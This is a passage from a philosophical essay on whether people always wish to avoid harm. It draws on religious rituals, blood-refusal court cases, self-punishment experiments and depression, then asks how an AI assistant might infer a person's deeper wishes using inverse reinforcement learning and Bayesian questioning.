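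The researchers detected no lasting physical harm. Three weeks after the festival, the participants rated their own health about half a point higher on a five-point scale than they had before it. This change was significantly better than the other men's, and participants who endured more pain improved more. The participants' quality of life also changed slightly more favorably than the other men's, but their depression and anxiety, which were low to begin with, didn't change.

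These results are fragile. Two men dropped out, only four were in the group with the most piercings, and a study this small could easily miss a modest harm. The men also chose whether to take part. Many people in the community believe that the ritual heals, and a man who believes this may rate his health higher afterwards even if it has not improved.

The participants' motives matter more here than whether the ritual works. In interviews they most often mentioned healing and better lives for themselves and their families, and they commonly perform the kavadi to keep a vow made in exchange for a favor from the god Murugan. A man who hopes Murugan will cure his back accepts the ritual's pain for a benefit he expects to be worth it, like a patient who agrees to surgery. If he made the vow for his daughter's recovery and she is already well, the pain may bring him nothing more, and he may bear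 it because he promised to. He is then closer to the scientist, unless he fears what the god will do if he breaks his word.

### The Jain fast to death

Some Jains, usually those who are very old or incurably ill, vow to fast until they die. They call this *sallekhana*. Jains believe that the soul is distinct from the body and passes through many lives, and that strong passions bind it to this cycle. They regard the fast as a way to let go of those passions.

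All three ways of seeing a sacrifice could apply here. A dying Jain might think of her body as no great loss, or hope for a better rebirth, or feel that she is giving up her last months with her family. But the *Tattvartha Sutra*, an ancient text that both main branches of Jainism accept, lists wishing to live, wishing to die and longing for pleasure in a future life among the faults in keeping the vow. By this standard, someone who fasts to gain such pleasures is doing it wrongly. The warning against wishing to live also suggests that people who take the vow still feel that wish.

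In 2006 a lawyer, Nikhil Soni, asked the Rajasthan High Court to stop the practice. He argued that it was suicide. There was also concern that old people might feel pressure to fast because it brings their families prestige. Jains replied that suicide comes from despair or some other passion, while the fast requires a person to be free of such passions. In August 2015 the court ruled that the fast was attempted suicide and that people who supported it could be prosecuted. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling three weeks later.

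The two sides were partly talking about different things. Jain doctrine implies that the person shouldn't want to die, but it can't show that a particular widow is at peace with her decision or made it freely.

### Training oneself out of self-concern

Monks have developed methods for weakening the wish to protect oneself. Shantideva, an eighth-century Indian Buddhist monk, described some of them in *The Way of the Bodhisattva*, a poem that Tibetan Buddhists still study. In one exercise, the monk imagines how he looks to someone he considers beneath him and practices feeling that person's envy of him. Shantideva also tells his own mind that it now belongs to others and orders it to think only of their good.

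A mind with no interest in its own comfort wouldn't need these orders. Shantideva wants comfort but wishes not to be moved by that desire, a higher-order wish like that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Unlike the addict's harmful craving, though, the concern Shantideva wants to be rid of protects him.

Suppose a Buddhist monk follows the traditional rule against eating after noon, and asks his AI assistant not to order him dinner even if he complains. At eight that evening he says he is starving. He wants to eat, and eating would probably do him good. But if the AI treated his hunger as the deeper wish because eating serves his well-being, it would be favoring a desire he has spent years trying to weaken.

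Shantideva doesn't value hardship for its own sake. He writes that a monk shouldn't harm his body for some trivial benefit, because he needs his body to help others. His reason is the good of others rather than the monk's own good, even though the advice looks like what the weak claim predicts.

He also recommends starting with small gifts. The Buddha, he says, first has people give away vegetables, so that in time they can give even their own flesh. Once someone sees his flesh as no different from a vegetable, giving it is no longer difficult. The training would change how he sees the sacrifice, so that he no longer feels he is losing something. An observer who met him only after the training might conclude that he had never wanted to protect himself.

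There are two reasons not to treat higher-order wishes as decisive. First, Shantideva also argues that self-concern makes people miserable, so a monk might undertake the training for his own happiness. Second, a person can endorse her self-denial because of an illness. Some people with anorexia also regard hunger as a weakness to overcome, and few of us would say that this settles what they want.

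### When a choice depends on a disputed belief

The strong claim requires that a person be informed. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion meets that requirement only if someone can be informed while relying on a belief that most other people think is false.

One answer is that an informed person has no false beliefs that bear on her choice. If a patient refused blood because she thought the hospital had poisoned it, we wouldn't call that an informed wish, and it is hard to see why a mistake about resurrection should be different. If accepting blood doesn't deprive anyone of eternal life, a patient who refuses it only because she believes it does would want the transfusion if she knew the truth. Brandt's theory leads naturally to this answer because it requires full information.

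The trouble is that someone has to decide which religious beliefs are true. A doctor or an AI would reach opposite conclusions about the same patient depending on their own view of God. It may also be unclear what the patient would want without her faith. Her friendships, marriage and sense of right and wrong may all depend on it, so without it she could have quite different wishes.

The other answer is to correct only the mistakes she would recognize as mistakes if she saw the relevant evidence. She should know how likely she is to die, what else the doctors can do, and what her religion currently teaches. If she knows all this and still refuses, her wish is informed. This seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by respecting someone's wishes. But it protects beliefs a person holds only because others have kept her from hearing anything else, and a closed community can also shape what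 she counts as evidence.

If the patient is refusing blood for the sake of her resurrection, the strong claim holds whether or not we correct her belief. If we correct it, she wasn't informed, and if we don't, she is choosing what she expects to be better for her. But she counts as wanting the transfusion only if we correct it. The fact that everyone wants not to end up worse off doesn't settle the question, since that wish is her reason for refusing.

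### What the courts required

Judges have had to decide such cases without settling whether the religion is true. Malette was unconscious when she reached an Ontario hospital in 1979, after a car crash that killed her husband. A nurse found the card in her purse and told the doctor, David Shulman. He gave her blood when her condition got worse, and continued after her daughter arrived and objected.

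Shulman said that Malette might have changed her religion, signed the card under pressure, not understood the risks, or changed her mind if she had known she was dying. The trial judge accepted that these doubts were honest but found no evidence for any of them, and awarded Malette $20,000. The Ontario Court of Appeal agreed. Doctors may usually treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because they can assume that the patient, as a reasonable person, would want them to. But Shulman knew that Malette had refused, so he couldn't assume this. The court didn't require proof that anyone had explained the risks to her, since the card was meant for situations in which nobody could explain them.

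In *Re T* (1992), the English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result. Miss T, a pregnant woman of about 20, was in hospital with pneumonia after a road accident, in severe pain and on a strong painkiller. Her mother was a devoted Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T had told her father that she was not one. After spending time alone with her mother, she suddenly told a nurse that she didn't want a transfusion. When she asked a doctor about alternatives, he told her that there were some and that she was unlikely to need blood. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had read or explained to her. Her baby was stillborn, and she became critically ill.

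The trial judge allowed the hospital to give her blood, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision. Lord Donaldson, one of the appeal judges, wrote that an adult may refuse treatment for irrational reasons or for none. Before honoring a refusal that could cost a patient her life, however, doctors should check several things:

- whether she was capable of making a decision this serious when she made it, given any pain, exhaustion or drugs
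- whether the decision was her own, or someone else had worn down her will
- whether she meant it to cover the situation that has now arisen
- whether it rested on an assumption that has turned out to be false

Miss T's refusal failed the test of scope because she made it when everyone was telling her she wouldn't need blood. Her father and her boyfriend believed she would accept blood rather than die. Lord Donaldson thought the evidence would also have supported a finding that she was in no condition to decide, or that her mother had overridden her will.

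Courts differ on what should happen when a patient's refusal is in doubt. In Ontario, a doctor needed evidence before he could set aside a clear refusal. Lord Donaldson wrote that doubt should be resolved in favor of preserving life, but even he didn't allow doctors to override a valid refusal by guessing that the patient would have changed her mind.

He can't have meant his rule about false assumptions to let doctors ignore a refusal because it depends on a religious belief they think false, given what he said about irrational reasons. His example of a false assumption was a patient's belief that there is an effective alternative to the blood she refuses. The law thus comes close to the answer that doctors should correct mistakes about the treatment and leave the patient's religion alone.

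An opinion article in Healthy Debate (2016) argues that this gives too much weight to the cards. It says many refusals are neither informed nor free, because the Witnesses' organization misstates the medical risks and benefits of blood and Witnesses face the threat of shunning. It recommends that doctors set aside cards of doubtful validity and ask for consent only when the patient is alone. Asking a conscious patient in private seems sensible whatever we think of her beliefs. Setting aside every card would go much further, and pressure on some Witnesses is no evidence that Malette didn't mean what she signed.

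The 2026 changes make older cards harder to interpret. Suppose a Witness who signed a card in 2019 refusing all blood products arrives unconscious at a hospital today. She may have refused red cells because of her own reading of the Bible, which the changes don't affect, or because she thought her religion forbade them, which it no longer does. AJWRB found that some of the religion's own web pages for doctors still listed red cells as forbidden two days after the September announcement, so she might not have heard about the change before losing consciousness.

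## Can a person have no wish at all to avoid harm?

Kidney donors, climbers, martyrs and Jehovah's Witnesses all tend to avoid harm when they can do so without giving up what they care about, so they don't refute the weak claim that everyone has some standing wish not to end up worse off. Only someone who is indifferent to her own harm, or who wants harm for its own sake, would refute it.

### Wanting something because it is bad

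Many philosophers have denied that anyone can want harm simply as harm. They hold a view called the *guise of the good*, which Alex Gregory defines as the claim that people only desire to do things they believe to be good in some way. Thomas Aquinas held this view, and *How Sinful Is Sin?* (Taliaferro and Knuths, 2023) traces it back to Socrates and Plato.

The guise of the good differs from the weak claim because "good in some way" doesn't have to mean good for oneself. Someone who wants to suffer because she thinks she deserves it sees her suffering as just, so she fits the guise of the good even if she has no wish to protect herself. The view rules out only a person who wants to be harmed and sees nothing good about it.

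In "Desiring the Bad" (1979), Michael Stocker argued that what people want often differs from what they think is good. People who are exhausted, ill or in despair may see as much good in the world as ever but be less and less moved to pursue it. People who are angry or hurt often want to do damage, sometimes to themselves, without believing that any good will come of it.

In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) tried to explain how this is possible by comparing desire with belief. Someone who believes that it is raining treats "it is raining" as true, but so does someone who daydreams about rain, in her imagination. The believer, unlike the daydreamer, aims to get the truth right, so she changes her mind when the evidence goes against her. This is why nobody can believe something she plainly sees to be false, such as that she is five inches taller than she really is.

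Someone who desires a thing treats it as something *to be brought about*. Velleman argues that desire aims only at what is attainable. People can wish for the impossible, and they can hope that something has already happened, but they can desire only what still seems possible. He finds no similar sign that desire tracks the good. If desire also aimed to get right what really ought to be brought about, nobody could desire a thing she saw as bad. He suggests that a desire is like an entry on a shopping list. The list may record what a household needs, or someone may have written it for fun after buying a lottery ticket.

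One of Velleman's examples is Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my Good." Elizabeth Anscombe suggested that Satan could see something good in evil, because choosing it keeps his will free and unsubmissive. Velleman replies that this would be "a rather sappy Satan", because he would really be pursuing liberty and glory.

In an example closer to ordinary life, a man who has suffered a terrible disappointment stays at home with the shades drawn, refuses all invitations and smashes some crockery. He smashes it because doing so seems worthless, and he would make a point of not doing it if he thought it was good for people in despair. He isn't trying to feel better, because that seems as absurd to him as everything else.

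Taliaferro and Knuths argue that people act on what appears to them to be good *or least bad*. This fits many desperate acts, since someone may see only terrible options and pick the one that seems least terrible. It doesn't fit Velleman's man with the crockery, who isn't looking for the best option. A defender of the guise of the good would have to say that nobody is really like that, and that the man has misread his own motives. Velleman thinks the man still cares about doing what makes sense given his mood, so his behavior isn't senseless. Gregory takes this as a hint that Velleman accepts something like a rival view, the *guise of reasons*, on which people desire to do only what they believe they have reason to do.

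If Velleman is right, the idea of wanting doesn't guarantee that everyone wants to avoid harm, so the weak claim has to rest on evidence about what people are like. The man in despair may be a counterexample while his mood lasts. If a friend left a hot meal at his door, he might let it go cold, though he could eat it without giving up anything he values. But his despair began with a disappointment, which suggests that he cared how his life went not long before. Whether he still wishes to avoid harm depends on whether a mood can remove a standing wish or only stop it from having any effect.

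### A wish to be badly off

Guilt might give someone a more lasting wish for harm. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) discusses Richard Kraut's example of a man who feels so guilty about past crimes that he punishes himself by taking a hard, boring and insignificant job. The job makes him miserable, as he intended.

The example looks like a problem for desire theories of well-being, which imply that it is good for the man to get what he wants. Heathwood answers that satisfying a desire can be good in itself and still leave a person worse off overall. For instance, a thirsty person who drinks from a polluted river satisfies one desire, but the illness that follows frustrates far more. The man with the miserable job also gets one thing he wants, but his days are full of frustrated desires, because to be bored is to want to be doing something else. The thirsty person was unlucky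 that the river was polluted, whereas a wish to be badly off can be satisfied only if the person is badly off.

A paradox arises if this wish is too strong. Suppose the job frustrates two of the man's desires, each with a strength of 3, so that his well-being is −6 before we count his wish to be badly off. If the wish has a strength of 4, satisfying it raises his well-being to −2. He is still badly off, so the wish is satisfied and the numbers are consistent. But suppose it has a strength of 10, as in Heathwood's version:

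- If the wish is satisfied, his well-being is −6 + 10 = +4. He is then not badly off, so the wish is not satisfied.
- If the wish is frustrated, his well-being is −6 − 10 = −16. He is then badly off, so the wish is satisfied.

The contradiction arises whenever the wish is at least as strong as the sum of the man's other frustrations (assuming nothing else is going well for him). Heathwood thinks the fault lies in the idea of such a desire and not in his theory, because a similar puzzle arises without any mention of well-being. If a person's only desire is that none of her desires be satisfied, she gets what she wants if and only if she doesn't. Perhaps nobody can have just one desire, or perhaps a desire like this is impossible, but he leaves the solution open.

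The paradox gives little support to the weak claim. Even under a desire theory, a person can consistently want to be badly off if that wish isn't too strong. Under hedonism, the wish can be of any strength, provided the pleasure of fulfilling it doesn't end the person's misery.

His reason for wanting to be miserable gives the weak claim better support. A miserable job punishes him only because he minds being miserable. He therefore seems to have the ordinary wish not to be harmed, and to choose the job because it goes against that wish. He would turn down a more pleasant job only because it would take away the punishment he thinks he deserves.

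### Indifference to pain

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except those he will feel on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one on a Wednesday. He knows how much the Tuesday operation will hurt and that he will be the one who feels it. When Tuesday comes, he hates the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit used the example to argue that a pattern of concern can be irrational even when the person has made no mistake about the facts.

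On a Monday, this man accepts more pain and gets nothing in return, which people wouldn't do if the weak claim were true. He still wants to avoid harm on the other six days, so he has some standing wish not to end up worse off. His case shows that such a wish could have gaps, though no real person is known to have this one.

People with *pain asymbolia*, a rare effect of brain damage, say that they feel pain but don't seem to mind it, and may not pull away from its source. The philosopher Colin Klein has argued that they have lost the usual concern for their own bodies. If he is right, one important part of the wish to avoid harm can disappear. But a person who doesn't mind pain may still mind losing her home or her friends, so these patients would refute the weak claim only if they had stopped caring about such losses too.

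### Do guilty people seek pain?

Psychologists have looked for a wish to be punished in ordinary people. In *When Guilt Evokes Self-Punishment*, Nelissen and Zeelenberg (2009) reported that people who feel guilty and cannot make amends sometimes punish themselves. In a study that used imaginary scenarios, participants denied themselves pleasures. In an experiment, participants who believed their lack of effort had cost a partner money penalized themselves. The researchers named this the *Dobby effect*, after the house-elf in the Harry Potter books who punishes himself when he disobeys.

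Brock Bastian and colleagues (2011) tested whether guilty people would accept physical pain. Pacific Standard's *Feel the Pain, Expel the Guilt* reports that two-thirds of 62 students wrote about a time they had rejected or excluded someone, and the rest wrote about an uneventful conversation. Half of the first group and all of the second then held a hand in ice water for as long as they could, while the other half of the first group used lukewarm water. According to the University of Queensland (2011), the students who had written about excluding someone kept their hands in the ice water for an average of 86.7 seconds, compared with 64.4 seconds for those who had written about a conversation. Guilt fell more than twice as much after ice water as after lukewarm water.

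This result might not be specific to guilt, because people in any bad mood might use pain as a distraction. Inbar, Pizarro and colleagues therefore added a comparison with sadness in *Moral Masochism* (2013). They had 46 students write about the time they had felt most guilty, the time they had felt most sad, or their last grocery trip. Each student then received six electric shocks. The first was a painless 30 volts, and before each later shock the student could raise or lower the voltage by 10 volts or leave it unchanged.

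The researchers excluded five students who had guessed the hypothesis, then averaged the five shocks that each remaining student had controlled. The guilty students chose 53.5 volts on average, the sad students 43.7 and the others 43.1. The highest average the procedure allowed was 60, so the guilty students had usually chosen to raise the voltage. Only 13 guilty students remained in the analysis, but the difference was about the same when the researchers added more students.

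The shocks were mild. Six of the researchers' colleagues tried them and began to find them unpleasant at about 56 volts on average, slightly above the guilty students' average. Willingness to take a shock like that is weak evidence of willingness to accept serious harm.

The students may also have wanted relief, not pain. Inbar and colleagues found that guilt declined more in those who took stronger shocks, though most students saw no connection between their guilt and the shocks. They also describe a later experiment by Nelissen in which people who had let someone down accepted stronger shocks only if that person was present, which suggests that they wanted to show remorse. Someone who accepts pain to feel less guilty or to earn forgiveness is using it to get something she wants. She would probably prefer a less painful way to get it, and Nelissen and Zeelenberg found that people punished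 themselves when they had no chance to make amends.

Later studies have cast doubt on the idea that pain relieves guilt. In *Guilt is effectively induced by a written auto-biographical essay* (2022), Schär, Vehlen and colleagues had 102 men write, in two sessions a week apart, about a serious wrong they had done to someone close to them. After writing, the men received painful heat or cold in one session and harmless warmth in the other. The essays made them feel guilty, but they felt no less guilty after the pain than after the warmth. The men didn't choose how much pain to take, so the study doesn't show whether guilty people seek pain, or rule out that pain relieves guilt only when a person has chosen it.

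In another experiment, Bocian and Baryla (*Pain(less) cleansing*, 2020) found that watching *other* people in pain reduced guilt, which is hard to explain as atonement. Shivaji and Fergus (2024) found that writing tasks like these, the usual way of producing guilt, didn't reliably separate guilt from shame, so some of the "guilty" participants may have mainly felt ashamed. The evidence that guilty people seek pain comes from a few small experiments, and none shows that anyone wants pain for its own sake.

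### Choosing sadness

Yael Millgram and colleagues (2015) found something that looks like a wish to feel bad. In three studies, people with depression were more likely than people without it to choose to look at sad pictures and listen to sad music. After learning a technique for making their emotional reactions stronger or weaker, they were also more likely to use it to strengthen their reactions to sad pictures. The researchers suggested that sadness may be familiar to depressed people and fit how they see themselves.

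A later study supports a simpler explanation, at least for the music. Sunkyung Yoon and colleagues (2020) repeated the music task and again found that depressed people preferred sad pieces. When asked why, they tended to say that the music was relaxing or soothing, and they reported feeling better after listening to it. If they were right about their reasons, they chose sad music to feel less bad, as the weak claim predicts. This doesn't explain why people would deliberately strengthen their reactions to sad pictures, so some depressed people may still have wanted to be sad.

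### Depression and missing wishes

Severe depression is a more serious challenge to the weak claim, because it can leave a person unable to do anything for herself. Some philosophers describe severely depressed people as wanting nothing at all. Tully, in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* (2017), uses such cases against desire theories of well-being. If a person's life goes badly only when she doesn't get what she currently wants, someone who wants nothing can't be badly off, but a severely depressed person clearly is. If she wants nothing, she has no wish to avoid harm, and the weak claim is false of her.

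However, a person who does nothing to help herself may still want to. *Depression and the Good* (2023), a first-person account on the Blog of the APA, rejects the idea that depressed people have no desires. The writer lay in bed desperately wanting to get up and live normally, but felt as unable to do it as someone in handcuffs. The writer was depressed because a badly wanted life no longer seemed possible. In such a case, the person has the wish but isn't moved to act on it. Mariqueo-Russell similarly distinguished how strong a desire is from how much it moves someone, though he was explaining self-sacrifice.

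Philosophers disagree about why the wish has no effect. Tenenbaum (2009), in *Evaluation without Motivation*, discusses *accidie*, an old name for the state of someone who still accepts that various things are good but isn't motivated to pursue any of them. Smith, in *Depression and Motivation*, thinks that philosophers have paid too little attention to the body, and that changes in bodily feelings and capacities are central to how depression affects motivation. This fits the account of lying in bed, in which getting up felt physically impossible.

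Other people with depression report feeling nothing. In *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, Yu argues that even they may have desires that their depression is masking. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if it falls. Similarly, a woman with depression might still be disposed to protect her health but show no sign of it until the depression lifts. This would be enough for the weak claim, which is only about standing wishes.

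But we need separate evidence that a masked wish is still there. Suppose the woman always went to her medical appointments, stopped when she became depressed, and started again when she recovered. This doesn't show that she wanted to be healthy all along, just as a person's appetite returning after a fever doesn't show that she was hungry the whole time. It would be better evidence if she had asked a friend during the depression to keep rebooking her appointments, or had been upset about missing them. If someone showed no such signs, we may not be able to tell whether the wish was masked or absent.

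The weak claim is therefore probably true of nearly everyone for most of their lives, but may be false of some people for a time. It can also be true of someone whose behavior shows no sign of the wish.

### How clinicians assess a decision

When Lord Donaldson listed what doctors should check before honoring a refusal, he began with whether the patient was capable of making the decision. Clinicians call this *decision-making capacity*. They usually assess it in an interview, and many use four criteria that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in 1988:

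- *Understanding*: can the patient explain her condition and her options in her own words?
- *Appreciation*: does she accept that this information applies to her?
- *Reasoning*: can she compare the options and say how her choice follows from what matters to her?
- *Choice*: can she state a decision and stick to it long enough for doctors to act on it?

Clinicians assess capacity for one decision at a time, so a patient may be able to choose her meals but not decide about surgery. They presume that an adult has capacity, and neither a psychiatric diagnosis nor an unwise choice is enough to show otherwise. In a large American study that Grisso and Appelbaum published in 1995, about three-quarters of patients hospitalized with depression did adequately on every test of decision-making ability.

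Depression can still affect a decision in ways that are easy to miss, particularly through appreciation. A patient may correctly report that most people recover after an operation yet be certain that she won't, and she may also think she doesn't deserve to. Her reasoning from these beliefs may be logical, so a clinician has to ask what she expects to happen to *her*, and why.

Clinicians also consider whether a choice is stable. A wish that appeared last week along with severe depression deserves more doubt than one the patient has held for twenty years. Linda Ganzini and colleagues (1994) asked older patients with major depression which life-sustaining treatments they would want, then asked again after treating the depression. Most of those who recovered gave much the same answers. But a minority, who had been more severely depressed and more hopeless than the others, wanted more treatment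 afterwards.

Stability is only a rough guide. Depression can last for years, and so can a wish that comes from it. But a rescuer decides in seconds, and a recent convert may fully mean a refusal she wrote last month.

Another test is whether the person endorses her own wish. This separates the monk, who wants to keep his rule about meals, from someone who is ashamed of what she feels driven to do and wants help to stop. But illness can also change what a person endorses. Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten young women with anorexia. Most did well on a standard test of capacity, yet some said that being thin mattered more to them than the risk of dying. They understood the danger and stood by their priorities, but it was hard to know whether those priorities were their own or part of the illness. A depressed woman who thinks she is worthless may likewise endorse a choice that harms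 her, because she relies on that same belief when she reflects on the choice.

It helps to know what the person cared about before she became ill, and whether her choice serves any of it. Malette's refusal of blood was part of a religious life she shared with other people. A sudden refusal that conflicts with everything a patient used to care about is more worrying, although people sometimes change their minds about what matters. If the decision can wait, clinicians who are unsure can treat the depression first and then ask again.

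## Can an AI infer the deeper wish from what a person says and does?

A clinician who doubts a patient's decision can interview her, treat her and ask again. An AI assistant often has less evidence, perhaps only a request, some earlier conversations and whatever the person does next. Suppose a woman asks her AI to help her give a kidney to a stranger. It could find her a transplant center, prepare her for the interviews and arrange her time off work. But if it is trying to do what she wants, it has to consider how well the request reflects her wishes.

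### Four explanations for one request

At least four explanations fit what she has asked for:

- A: She understands the cost and accepts it for the sake of something she values more.
- B: She misjudges the risk, and would probably change her mind if she understood it.
- C: She doesn't regard what she would lose as a harm.
- D: She is indifferent to being harmed, or wants to be harmed.

Only D conflicts with the weak claim. Under C, she may want very much not to end up worse off, but she doesn't think this loss would make her worse off, just as a Stoic doesn't think a headache would.

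A simple model shows why the request can't settle the matter. Suppose she chooses whatever maximizes her own well-being plus a weight λ times the recipient's. If the recipient gains *b* from the kidney and she expects to lose *h*, donating is worth λ*b* − *h* to her. To allow for people who care unusually little about their own harm, we can multiply *h* by another number, *k*, which is 1 for most people, 0 for someone who is indifferent and negative for someone who wants to be harmed:

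*V* = λ*b* − *kh*

In the following table, which uses invented numbers, the recipient gains 100 and the donor really loses 10, at least by most people's standards.

| Explanation | λ | *h* | *k* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accepts the cost | 0.20 | 10 | 1 | +10 |
| B: misjudges the risk | 0.05 | 2 | 1 | +3 |
| C: sees no harm in it | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | +5 |
| D: indifferent to harm | 0.05 | 10 | 0 | +5 |

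All four women would ask for the same help, because *V* is positive in every row. Only the first cares enough about the recipient to accept the full loss. An AI that sees the request learns only that λ*b* is greater than *kh*, which isn't enough to work out three unknown numbers.

### Inferring goals from behavior

In *reinforcement learning*, engineers choose a *reward function*, which scores what a system does, and train the system to score well. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an AI instead observes someone's behavior and infers which reward function she seems to be pursuing. This is useful because people find it hard to write down everything they want.

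The AI needs some assumption about how goals lead to behavior. The simplest is that people always do what best serves their goals. A looser assumption is *noisy rationality*, which means that people sometimes choose the worse option, but less often when it is much worse. If donating is worth *V* to a noisily rational woman and refusing is worth 0, she donates with probability *e*<sup>*V*</sup>/(*e*<sup>*V*</sup> + 1). With the values in the table, that probability is at least 95 percent in every row, so her request barely changes how likely each explanation is.

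Noisy rationality also treats errors as random, but many are systematic. A man who buys cigarettes every morning and regrets it every night makes the same mistake hundreds of times. An AI that expects mistakes to average out would conclude that he really wants to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI can't avoid this by working out a person's goals and errors together from behavior alone.

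### Goals and errors that fit the same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by her reward function, *R*, and her *planner*, *p*, which turns a reward function into behavior and contains all her biases and blind spots. The AI observes only the resulting policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are a possible explanation of her behavior if *p*(*R*) = π.

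The one-line proof is that for any reward function, there is a planner whose output doesn't depend on it and is always the person's policy π. An AI could therefore know exactly what a person would do in every possible situation and still be unable to rule out any goal. More data would not help, because there would be no more behavior to observe.

Three extreme explanations always fit:

- She wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
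- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always gets it wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an AI that prefers the simplest explanation is more likely to settle on one of these silly ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. The silly explanations are about as simple as any can be, since each adds almost nothing to a description of the behavior. A realistic account of a person is more complex because it has to include the details of her biases, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

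We also can't tell a goal from its opposite by favoring simpler explanations. If a person wants *R* and has planner *p*, reversing both gives someone who wants the opposite of *R* and is systematically wrong about how to get it. The two behave identically, and the second explanation is only slightly longer. For example, a donor who accepts a safer operation might want to protect her health, or she might want to be hurt and consistently choose whatever prevents it. Her behavior fits both explanations, though nobody would believe the second.

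The simplicity part of the argument is less secure than the proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for reasonable languages, and "reasonable" is hard to define. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account must be more complicated than the silly ones, but they support this only with informal arguments.

### Assumptions that make inference possible

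People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behavior. They call these assumptions *normative* because they concern which goals are plausible and what counts as a mistake.

In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that only one combination of cards could beat. Bob is acting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have the winning cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. Her choice could be explained by a wish to win or a wish to lose.

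We could find out more by watching Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards. If she then bets when she will win and folds when she will lose, she seems to want money. But we are assuming that people with perfect information usually get what they want in simple situations. We could also look at how Alice reaches her decision, for example whether she calculates odds or studies Bob's face. If Alice is human, this would require knowing what the processes in her brain represent.

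What a person says is part of her behavior, so the proof applies to it too. A donor's explanation of her motives is evidence only if we assume that she is sincere and knows what they are. Both assumptions are usually reasonable, though most of the guilty students who chose stronger shocks didn't connect the shocks with their guilt.

Later researchers have studied how much the assumptions matter. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to have an AI learn a simulated person's biases instead of being told what they were. This required assuming either that the person was close to rational or that the AI already knew her goals in some of the tasks it saw. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong one, but it required approximations that reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan (2022) showed that a small error in the AI's model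 of a person can, in the worst case, lead to an arbitrarily large error about what she wants. They also found conditions under which the error about her goals stays small. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024), however, found that several standard methods are highly sensitive to mild errors in the model.

People seem to start making such assumptions before they can talk. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 infants short animations. In one version, a character jumped a low barrier to reach one companion but refused a medium barrier. To reach another companion, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. Then both companions stood on level ground, the same distance away. The infants looked longer when the character went to the companion for whom it had jumped only the low barrier, which suggests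 that this choice surprised them. The researchers got the same result with ramps and gaps instead of barriers. Across all three experiments, the infants looked at that choice for 27 seconds on average and at the other for 22.

Liu and colleagues explain this with a model similar to the one for the kidney donor. The infants assume that a character chooses the action whose reward most exceeds its burden, so they infer the reward it must expect from the burden it accepts. In 2022, Shari Liu and several of the same colleagues found that infants of about one year old also make this inference from danger. They expected a character to prefer whatever it had crossed a deeper trench to reach, although the jumps were otherwise identical.

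The infants treat what someone puts up with to reach a goal as a sign of how much they want it, which is explanation A. They can do this partly because they also saw the character refuse to jump. A character that jumped every barrier might not mind jumping. Similarly, if the donor had once decided against giving part of her liver because that operation is more dangerous, her refusal would be evidence that she weighs harm to herself. An AI that knew only about the harms she accepted would not have that evidence.

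### Two questions for the donor

An AI can also ask questions whose answers would differ depending on which explanation is true. For example, it could first give the woman accurate information about the risks and ask whether she wants to go ahead. If she does, it could tell her about a safer operation that would give the recipient the same kidney at the same time, and ask whether she would prefer that.

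All the numbers in this example are invented. The first column of the table shows how likely the AI thinks each explanation is before it asks anything. The next two show how likely a woman who fits each explanation would be to go ahead, and how likely she would be to accept the safer operation. The last two show how likely each explanation is once the AI has heard both answers.

| Explanation | Before asking | Goes ahead | Accepts safer operation | After going ahead and accepting | After going ahead and declining |
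|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accepts the cost | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| B: misjudges the risk | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| C: sees no harm in it | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| D: indifferent or wants harm | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The results come from Bayes' rule. For explanation A, 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.513. The same calculation gives 0.0475 for B, 0.045 for C and 0.0045 for D, and the four add up to 0.61. Dividing 0.513 by 0.61 gives 0.84. (This assumes that for a woman of a given kind, her answer to one question doesn't affect her answer to the other.)

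Telling the woman about the risk is a good way to check whether she had misjudged it. If she then withdraws, the probability that she had misjudged it rises from 0.25 to 0.73. If she goes ahead, it falls to 0.07. But her decision doesn't show whether she wishes to avoid harm. A woman who accepts the harm, one who sees no harm in it and one who wants to be harmed are all equally likely to go ahead, so the AI's estimate of their relative probabilities doesn't change.

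The safer operation does test for the standing wish because, in the model, it reduces *h* and leaves λ*b* unchanged. The woman's answer therefore depends on whether she sees the operation as harmful and minds being harmed, not on her concern for the recipient. The probability that she is indifferent to harm or wants it falls to less than 0.01 if she accepts and rises to 0.35 if she declines. This applies the weak claim's prediction to one person.

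Even after the woman declines, there is a 0.23 chance that she is making an ordinary sacrifice. She may distrust the surgeon, or the safer operation may be in a city where she knows nobody. An AI should ask why she declined before drawing any conclusion about her attitude to harm.

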